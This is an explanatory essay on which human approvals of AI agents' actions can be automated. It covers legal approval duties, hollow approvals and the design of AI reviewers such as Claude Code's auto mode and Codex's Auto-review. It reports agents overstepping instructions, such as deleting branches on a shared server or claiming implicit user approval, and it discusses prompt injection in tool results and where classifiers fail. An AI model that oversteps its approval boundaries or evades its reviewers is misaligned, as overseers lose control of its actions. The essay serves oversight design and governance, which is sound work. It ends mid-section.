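# Which human approvals of AI agents' actions can legitimately be automated

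## Where approval duties over AI agents come from and how they come to be automated

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Organisations that use AI agents often require a person to approve some actions before they take effect. In practice, a script or a second AI system often gives the approval instead, or a person clicks a button without looking at what is on the screen. Lawyers, software companies and safety researchers disagree about when such automation is legitimate, partly because they disagree about how well people and machines catch mistakes and about what an approval is for.

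The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts language models that work as "copilots", producing text or images on request, with agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. In law, however, an agent is a person who has agreed to act on another's behalf and under that other's control. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be an agent in this sense, though a number of scholars dissent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". If that is right, when an AI system approves a payment, no additional legal person has approved it. Any force the approval has must come from the people who set the system up and the authority they held at the time.

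### What an approval step looks like

The basic way to require approval is to pause the agent before it acts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists run computing workflows with the help of coding agents. Before an agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a workflow, the platform can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. By default, the agent works freely inside the user's own project and asks before making riskier changes. It asks before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

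Approval systems also need a rule for when nobody responds. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents across a company, approval lets the action go ahead, rejection ends it, and a missed deadline either ends it or leaves it on hold. The approval step is meant to separate an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to carry it out. Competence does not give an agent that authority, since a model "may be certain about a decision it has no right to make" (*Agentic Artifact Creation*, 2026).

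Suppose a company's purchasing agent proposes to pay a 40,000-euro invoice from a new supplier, and company policy requires the finance manager's approval. The software holds the payment and sends the manager a request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that the request include the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences, as well as the proposed action. The manager's recorded answer is a sign-off, and the log should show who gave it and when. If nobody answers in time, the system should typically block the payment.

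In October 2025, the expense-software company Ramp announced agents for coding, approving and paying invoices. According to *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents* (Bramwell, 2025), the platform they work in can take an invoice to payment in as few as three clicks.

### Who made the rule

An approval duty is a requirement that a person approve an action before it takes effect. It can come from a statute, a professional rule, a contract, a company policy or a product's default setting, and these sources differ in important ways.

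The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since 1 July 2026, is a clear example of an approval duty set by statute. A health insurer may not deny a claim as medically unnecessary until its medical director has individually reviewed the denial. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. European law has looser versions of this duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites human intervention under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation and human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. Oversight under Article 14 means that people can monitor a system, intervene and override it, which differs from approving each action.

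Professional rules bind the members of a licensed occupation. American licensing boards for engineers generally let an engineer seal only drawings that the engineer prepared or supervised. Contracts can also restrict licensed work. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes terms that forbid customers to provide tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". An older version of OpenAI's terms, preserved by the tracking site ConductAtlas, also barred the automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including financial activities, without human review. It is debatable whether a single supplier payment is a high-stakes decision, but a company that ran its purchasing agent on OpenAI's models under those terms would have had to consider the question, regardless of its own invoice policy.

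In the example, the duty comes from company policy. Such policies sometimes implement a statute. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, as Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s ‘Swiss Army statute’* explains, requires publicly traded companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorisation". These companies have considerable freedom in designing their approvals, but they must require some form of authorisation.

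Product defaults are the weakest source of approval duties, and probably the one most users meet first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode that asks the user before most edits, commands and network connections. Sessions used to start in Manual by default everywhere. On several subscription plans they now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions "instead of you", while enterprise accounts still start in Manual. Users can switch between the two, and an administrator can remove auto mode for the whole organisation.

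Whoever imposed a duty can lift it, but those bound by it cannot. Anthropic could change its own default, and Arizona's legislature could change its own statute. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that, from 26 September 2025, a medical director who denies a request for prior authorisation (an insurer's consent in advance of treatment) no longer has to physically sign the written denial, although the insurer must still record which director was responsible. An insurer that had dropped the signature a year earlier, on the reasonable ground that it served little purpose, would have been in breach. Arizona also tightened its requirements when the duty of individual review took effect in summer 2026.

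By the same logic, the finance manager cannot waive the company's rule about new suppliers unless the policy gives the manager that power. The company's software vendor cannot waive it either. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* states that an AI agent that approves expenses may already be active for new businesses that keep the default workflows. If such a business has a written policy requiring a manager to approve every expense, the vendor's default does not change that policy, but it makes the policy easy to breach without noticing. A company that lifts its own rule is also still bound by its contracts and by statute. Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, leave their holder responsible no matter who does the work.

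### What the approval is for

Rules of this kind seldom state their purpose. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize even policymakers who deliberately put a person into an automated process for rarely saying what they want the person to do, so it is impossible to tell whether the rule has worked. They list nine possible roles, including some less admirable ones, such as simply preserving a job. Four of the nine matter most for approvals.

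The obvious purpose of human approval is to catch errors. A reviewer may notice that a decision is plainly wrong, correct on paper but wrong in the circumstances, or reflects a bias in the data. The finance manager might spot that the bank account on the invoice does not belong to the supplier, or might know that the goods never arrived.

Approval can also make someone answerable. If the supplier turns out to be fictitious, the company knows whom to ask. The manager doesn't have to be especially good at detecting fraud to serve this purpose, and an organisation might want a named person even where software makes fewer mistakes.

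A third purpose is to give the person affected a decision made by a human. A supplier is unlikely to care who decided to pay the invoice, but this matters a great deal to a patient whose insurer refuses treatment. Julie Willoughby, who sponsored the Arizona bill, said in a statement quoted by Fox News that the law ensures "a doctor, not a computer, is making medical decisions".

Finally, approval slows things down, sometimes intentionally. A day's delay gives the finance manager time to telephone the supplier. Vendors offer to remove this delay. When Microsoft announced AI approvals for its Copilot Studio product, it promised that approvals that used to take days could happen in seconds, and that companies would collect more early-payment discounts as a result.

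Automation can serve one of these purposes and fail to serve another. An automated check might find more bad invoices than the manager does and yet leave nobody answerable for the ones it misses, so whether automation "works" depends on which purpose the particular duty serves.

### Five ways to approve one invoice

In the straightforward case, the manager opens the request, compares the invoice with the purchase order, perhaps makes a call, and approves. This serves every purpose the rule might have. It takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, which a manager can easily spare for one invoice but not for several hundred a day.

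Alternatively, the manager clicks "approve" without reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute this habit more to the design of the work than to laziness. The person who wants the agent to finish a task is also the one guarding against its mistakes. Repeated prompts produce "approval fatigue", and people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, particularly if they see it before forming their own view. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a prompt may be too technical to follow, or may arrive after the meaningful decision. If the purchasing agent has already placed the order and the goods are in the warehouse, the manager has little left to decide. A sign-off recorded as a person's although no person considered the matter is a hollow approval. Its log entry has the right name, time and decision,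 and nothing in it distinguishes the sign-off from a careful one.

An allow-rule, which approves every action of a stated kind in advance, can also let the payment through without anyone being asked. Allow-rules can have unintended gaps. For example, Sage Intacct's *About AP purchase invoice approvals in Accounts Payable* describes a rule that sends each invoice to the approver assigned to that supplier. If a supplier has no assigned approver, the software bypasses the rule, and a new supplier may not have one yet. A company that also uses departmental approval still gets a human check, but one relying on the supplier rule alone may not. A cruder method is a script that logs in as the manager and approves the payment.

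The fourth possibility is an AI reviewer, a separate AI system that allows or blocks the agent's proposed action in place of a person. With Microsoft's AI approvals, a company writes its criteria in ordinary language and supplies the documents, and the system returns a decision with an explanation. Microsoft suggests using it for invoices, purchase orders and applications from new suppliers, alone or alongside human stages. Ramp's agent approves expenses that clearly comply with policy and fall below a limit the customer can set (Ramp's example is $1,000), and it passes uncertain cases to a person. An AI reviewer examines the individual invoice, which an allow-rule does not do, but it holds no office in the company, whereas the finance manager does.

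Last, the manager may have approved the payment beforehand. A standing approval is a person's advance approval of a defined class of future actions, with limits on scope and time. In January, for example, the manager might have authorised the agent to pay any invoice under 50,000 euros until the end of the year, provided that it matches a purchase order and comes from a supplier that the procurement team has vetted. Whether this approval covers the new supplier's invoice depends on whether the team vetted that supplier. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate authority by ratifying rules instead of individual actions, and the American accounting provision expressly accepts "general" authorisation.

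A standing approval and an allow-rule can look identical in software, but they differ in who made them and how narrowly they are written. A standing approval comes from the person whose approval the duty requires, while an allow-rule may come from whoever installed the program. AWS advises tying each advance grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, keeping it auditable and revocable, and either excluding higher-risk operations or reconfirming approval for them at intervals. It warns against "wildcard" grants, which approve all future operations of a type with no further limits, because they effectively remove human oversight of those operations.

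### Lifting a duty and faking its performance

"We automated the approval" can describe two quite different acts. The company's board might conclude that human approval of mid-sized invoices costs more than it saves, and amend the policy so that the agent may pay any invoice under 50,000 euros that matches a purchase order. These payments are then logged as "no approval required". Alternatively, the board might do nothing, and the finance department, tired of the queue, might give a script the manager's password. The agent would pay the same invoices just as quickly and with the same risk of fraud, but they would be logged as "approved by finance manager".

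In the first case, the board has lifted the duty, so auditors, insurers and the board's own members can see that no person checks these payments, and they can object, price the risk or reverse the change. In the second, the finance department has kept the duty but faked the checks. Outsiders and board members then rely on a check that never took place, and people who had no authority over the rule have in effect abolished it. The US Code text published by GovInfo requires the officers who sign a company's financial report to disclose significant deficiencies in the "design or operation" of its internal controls to the auditors and the audit committee. An open change of policy alters the design, which anyone can examine. A faked approval is a failure of operation that leaves the design looking sound, and officers who do not know of it cannot disclose it.

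*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when a regulation exempts systems that involve a human, organisations have an incentive to claim human involvement that exists in name only and to be vague about what the person does.

Honest labelling is necessary here but not sufficient. Ramp's activity feed displays the agent's recommendation separately from any reviewer's override, so a reader can tell them apart. But if the policy requires the finance manager's approval, an entry that truthfully reads "approved by AI" records a breach. A standing approval deceives nobody if it is recorded as one, with its date and limits, and whether it satisfies the duty then depends on whether the rule allows approval in advance. If it is recorded as a fresh decision on a particular invoice, it becomes hollow too.

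There are three broad views on how far automation may go. The first is that a required approval must be a person's own judgement. The second is that an AI reviewer may give the approval if it checks actions at least as well as the people it replaces. The third is that the answer depends on the kind of decision, and that organisations should automate approvals in stages, starting with routine and reversible actions, while people continue to approve the rest.

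## The case that a required approval must be a person's own judgement

The strictest of the three views holds that where a rule requires a person's approval, a person must consider the matter and decide it. Legislators, data protection regulators and courts have done most to develop this view. They usually have in mind an organisation's decision about an individual, such as whether to grant a loan, stop a benefit or close an account. They argue that the individual is owed someone who can understand the decision, change it and answer for it.

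A driver whom a ride-hailing platform suspends for suspected fraud loses income from that day. There may be an innocent explanation that the designers of the fraud software never considered, such as a broken phone that caused a run of cancelled trips. The explanation helps only if someone at the company can understand it, has the power to restore the account, and has to answer for a refusal. A current AI system could probably understand the explanation too, and the company could give it the power to restore accounts. The argument for requiring a person's judgement therefore depends largely on answerability. An AI system could not answer for a refusal, because it holds no position that it could lose and owes the driver nothing.

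More accurate software does not satisfy people who believe that a required approval must be a person's own judgement. Suppose that software wrongly suspends one driver in a thousand, and human reviewers wrongly suspend two. Drivers as a group are better off with the software, but its lower error rate doesn't address the complaint of a driver who lost a livelihood without anybody considering the case.

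The idea is older than AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. A European directive of 1995 extended the principle beyond the courts, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has included it since 2018.

### Article 22 and the Uber cases

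Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

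Whether an organisation could escape these rules by adding an employee who clicks "confirm" depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted. Rijo quotes European regulators' 2017 guidelines as requiring human involvement that is "not a token review". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber litigation, summarises the same guidelines as requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

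The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Having a person at the lender give the final answer does not necessarily change this, because the score may already have determined the outcome. The same reasoning might apply to an AI agent whose recommended refusals a loan officer almost always accepts, although the court considered a score that one company supplied to another.

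Amsterdam's courts have given the most detailed judicial account of a human review that fell short. Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated each case under internal protocols. Two team members had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the district court accepted this description and, as the law firm De Clercq reports, found "meaningful human intervention".

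On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. It concluded that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber had also not made clear the reviewers' "qualifications and level of knowledge", according to a passage of the ruling quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible.

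The two courts had much the same account of Uber's process. The district court considered it enough that the procedure included two reviewers, while the appeal court asked what the reviewers had contributed. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that their involvement made a difference, not that they had looked at nothing. That standard is harder for a company to meet than showing that a review took place. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and pointed out that the ruling concerned only a few drivers.

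The court read the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision as covering only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading, since a person may badly need an explanation when an algorithm largely determined the outcome and a human took the final step. While the reading stands, a company that successfully claims human involvement also avoids this duty to explain its software. The three drivers won an explanation because the human review failed the test. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for not complying with the April decision.

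A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human".

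The fine is weaker evidence about hollow approvals than its size suggests. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch regulator did not have to judge whether a reviewer had done enough. Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company told Reuters its policies include human reviews.

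### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK

British law now has an explicit test for whether a decision is solely automated. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

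The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed an answer on 31 March 2026 in the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making). It gives five criteria, which it describes as non-exhaustive. The human involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
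- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

Suppose an AI agent screens 400 job applications and proposes rejecting 350, and a recruiter has to approve the rejections before the emails go out. The recruiter must look at each of the 350 while the candidate can still be kept in. Even with a button for keeping candidates in, the recruiter lacks real discretion if their manager expects staff to follow the agent's ranking. The recruiter also needs to know what the ranking measures and where it tends to go wrong, and has to consider each application as well as its rank. At three minutes each, this takes more than seventeen hours, which gives the employer a reason to look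 for something cheaper.

A cheaper method is a spot check. If the recruiter reads 35 of the 350 applications and finds no mistakes, the employer has some evidence that the agent is reliable overall, but the other 315 decisions go unchecked. The ICO says that ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement, and the British test applies to each decision.

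According to the ICO, employers also cannot count the work of building the system as human involvement in a decision, even if people chose the data, set the thresholds and tested the results. Design happens long before the system decides anything about a real person and cannot directly alter a particular outcome. The designers could not have considered the candidate with the unusual career, because they did not know this candidate would apply. Typing in the data for the system to process does not count either.

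Human review comes too late if the organisation has already applied the decision. The ICO wants the human involved before then, while the recommendation can still change. In one of its examples, a bank's software raises customers' credit limits based on their spending and repayments, and a human looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats that as solely automated. A later review may correct a mistake, but customers have to complain to get that review.

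The draft does not require much formality. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts the manager's involvement as meaningful. The example does not mention an interview, although an interview saved Uber's fourth decision in Amsterdam. The ICO does advise organisations to record how the human was involved.

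These criteria are provisional. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May and, as far as its later documents show, has not published a final version. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. For that code, it asked companies to submit evidence about AI agents by 20 November, including their security, their logs and who is legally responsible for the data they use (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The statutory test is already in force, but a court could read "meaningful" more loosely or more strictly than the draft does.

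### Applying a person's rule or making a decision

The ICO defines a decision narrowly, so not every automatic refusal needs a human reviewer. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its system accepts or rejects each card accordingly, a human has made the decision and the system only applies it. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software examines a person's rental history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals" to decide whether they may rent an expensive property. Here the software evaluates the person, so the software makes the decision.

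For AI agents, this is probably the most useful distinction in the draft. An allow-rule can be like the card reader. If an employer requires a driving licence, and the agent rejects applicants who say that they have none, then the employer has made the decision. If the agent rejects applicants who seem unlikely to stay long, the agent has made it, even if the employer wrote the instruction to look for people who would stay. The same line helps with standing approvals. The finance manager's advance approval of matched invoices from vetted suppliers leaves little to judge. A manager who authorises payment of "any invoice that looks legitimate" has handed over the judgement. (The UK rules would rarely apply to the invoice itself, because they protect individuals and most suppliers are companies.)

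The line also explains why the draft counts a rule set in advance as a possible human decision but not a system designed in advance, which seems inconsistent. The shop's owner can know exactly which cards the reader will refuse, whereas the designers of the lettings software cannot know whom it will refuse because that depends on an evaluation that has not happened yet.

Harsh but simple rules are harder to classify. An employer might program its clocking-in system to issue a formal warning after every third late arrival, with nobody reviewing the data. This is as mechanical as the card reader, and the employer can foresee the result. But an employee who was late because of a hospital appointment loses what the view is supposed to protect, the chance for someone to notice that the rule doesn't suit their case. The ICO says only that a human's simple rule takes the matter outside the provisions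 "in some situations", so it is unclear whether this is one of them.

### The EU AI Act

By contrast, the EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems and the organisations that use them, rather than individual decisions. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

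Article 14 of the AI Act resembles the ICO's list, but an overseer who watches a stream of outputs and can halt it may satisfy Article 14 and still fail the British test for every person whose case is in the stream. Compliance with the AI Act is therefore no defence to a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, which still applies alongside it.

Article 14(5) is the exception. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera feed to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is nearly the strict view, since it requires human judgement before every action and a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. However, EU or national law may waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration,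 border control and asylum where that law treats two checks as disproportionate. A false match is more likely to lead to someone losing their liberty in these settings than in any others.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including biometric identification and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation.

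### Decisions reserved to clinicians

American states have written some of the strictest versions of the rule for health insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI when they review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

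The statute thus regulates both who decides and what they must consider. A physician with the right licence who signs a batch of denials without opening the files has still not done what the law requires. Patients suing the insurer Cigna allege that its doctors did roughly this.

California's ban on software, like Arizona's requirement that a medical director review each denial, is aimed at decisions that hurt the patient. A patient has little reason to object when an algorithm approves a scan within seconds. This is consistent with the view, which is based on what an organisation owes to the person it is about to harm. The ban names denials, delays and modifications, but the sentence in the California text that reserves determinations of medical necessity to clinicians would, read literally, also cover approvals. Insurers that let software approve requests are relying on the narrower reading.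 The UK's general rule does not distinguish between harmful and favourable decisions, and an automated decision in someone's favour can be significant too. The UK's separate rules for law enforcement, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, count only adverse effects.

### Where the law permits automation and where it forbids it

UK law is the biggest problem for the strict view. It has the most carefully worded test of human involvement but no longer requires that involvement in most decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the 2025 Act as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The employer with 350 rejections could generally let the agent send them. It would have to give the candidates information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

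There are respectable reasons to automate decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, lists faster outcomes, more consistent application of rules and better fraud detection among the possible benefits. Human review is expensive, and reviewers miss many errors. The same document reports that 91% of British adults are concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human input. That is evidence that people want something like a rule requiring a person's own judgement, though it does not measure how many would wait an extra week for a loan to get it.

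The safeguards also preserve part of what the strict view requires. A candidate who requests human intervention should reach someone who can understand the decision and change it. But the candidate loses the right to have a person judge the case before the decision is made, without having to ask. That loss is small where a mistake is easy to reverse, but large for a suspended driver, who earns nothing through the platform while the appeal is pending, and for people who do not know how to complain or are afraid to. The strict view is therefore most persuasive for decisions that take effect immediately and cause hardship while they are in force.

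For most decisions, then, the British rule is that a firm may automate but may not then claim that a human was involved. This demands less than the strict view does, but it is useful because the four safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. An employer whose recruiter clicks through the rejections will probably believe that it owes the candidates none of these safeguards. If the clicking was not meaningful, the decisions were solely automated, and the candidates are worse off than if the employer had openly used software and granted them the safeguards.

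The mistake seems to be common. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to a note published by Chambers. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that many had described their tools as decision support, although the evidence often showed no meaningful human involvement. So small a group may not be typical, but the finding gives reason to doubt an inference in the ICO's own impact assessment. The assessment notes that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised data report automated decision-making, and infers that many of the others keep a human involved, but some of them may be automating decisions under a different name.

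Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government could declare that a brief glance is enough for some types of decision. This would openly remove the duty, which an employer cannot do for itself, but a person affected by the decision might not notice the difference.

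Prohibitions remain in narrower areas. In the UK, an organisation may not take a significant decision solely by automated means using special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, unless the decision is based entirely on the person's explicit consent, is necessary for a contract, or is required or authorised by law. The last two exceptions also require a substantial public interest. This rule would apply to an AI agent that refuses health insurance claims. Organisations also may not automate significant decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public purposes that spares them the usual balancing of interests. British police face a similar ban for sensitive data, with exceptions for explicit consent and legal authority.

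The bans are broader elsewhere. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR still prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means, with three exceptions. California's ban on denials by software has no exception for patients who consent. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will also have no exception for consent when it takes effect.

All of these rules protect people from decisions about them. Most of what AI agents do, however, is edit files, run commands, pay companies and submit computing jobs. Approval steps for these actions mostly exist to prevent expensive mistakes, and no applicant or patient is owed an explanation. Someone who holds the strict view can still insist that a policy requiring the finance manager's approval means the finance manager's own. But the view gives a company much less reason to keep such a policy when software might catch more of the mistakes.

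## The case for letting an AI reviewer approve

A developer who works with a coding agent may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of permission prompts a day. Most are for harmless commands, and many developers soon stop reading them. The makers of these agents argue that an approval step in a coding tool exists to stop harmful actions, such as deleting a company's database or leaking a password, and that a separate AI reviewer protects users better than they protect themselves when they approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic has built such a reviewer into Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenAI has built one, called Auto-review, into its coding agent, Codex.

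Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes permission prompts as a burden because users have to make security decisions in the middle of other work. In the company's tests, auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) add in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent prompts create risks. Frustrated users switch to a mode with no checks or write allow-rules that cover almost anything, so for them the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is no reviewer.

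Approval prompts also stop people from leaving an agent to work alone. According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Both companies sell agents that are worth more to customers if they can run for hours, so the companies have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to favour this argument.

Trębacz and colleagues argue against letting the agent decide for itself which actions are safe, because an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas a reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. Auditors have a similar reason for separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. The separation is weaker here than between two employees, because the agent and its reviewer usually come from the same company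 and may even be the same model, so they could miss the same problems.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing login test, upload the fix and clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent might take forty actions. Anthropic's current manual describes a fixed order in which auto mode handles each action.

Claude Code first applies the rules that the developer or the company has set. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule usually lets it through. For example, an allow rule for the project's test command lets the tests run immediately. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, such as one for all shell commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

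If no rule settles the matter, the agent can generally read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, except for certain protected files. It can therefore open the login test and rewrite it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers can inspect such edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, the model that acts as reviewer. In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so the model spends the extra time and compute only on doubtful ones. The second review clears many harmless actions that the quick check would have blocked, but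 it also lets through a few dangerous ones.

The classifier compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The default block rules cover four broad kinds of harm:

- destroying data or sending it to outsiders;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs;
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source;
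- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

A company can edit these rules and tell the classifier which servers and code repositories belong to it.

In the example, the classifier would normally allow the agent to upload the fix to the project's own repository but would probably block the clean-up. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on a shared server. The company says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

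### What the classifier reads

The classifier gets the user's messages, most of the agent's proposed actions and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code withholds everything the agent has written about its own actions, because the classifier might accept an agent's claim that, for example, the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Claude Code also withholds the results of the agent's commands from the reviewer, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. A separate check scans these results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

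In Anthropic's tests, giving the classifier the agent's text and the results of its commands as well made it do worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen design also has a drawback, because it withholds the results of commands. If the agent proposes to cancel job 123, which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number on the server or made it up.

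When a main agent delegates work to a helper agent, the helper receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a task the main agent thought up itself can look as if the user had ordered it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. It also reviews the helper's actions as they happen, and the finished work before the main agent reads the report.

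When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't happen. Claude Code also denies an action if the reviewing server returns no verdict.

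### How Auto-review works in Codex

Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent works without review inside the sandbox but must request approval to do anything outside it, such as contacting a website. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent then answers in place of the user and gives a reason. After a refusal, the first agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

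A user who disagrees with Auto-review's refusal of an action can approve one retry of that exact action. Auto-review also checks the retry, and can refuse it again if OpenAI's or the company's policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. It can therefore overrule a person's explicit approval, a safeguard that an ordinary human approval step lacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a reviewer should read. Auto-review's reviewer, from OpenAI, receives the agent's visible messages and command results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, so it could check where the job number came from. But it reads the agent's account of its own conduct, which Anthropic found to cause errors. Anthropic's results come from its own classifier and a small set of cases, so they don't show that OpenAI made the wrong choice for a different system.

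### From research preview to default

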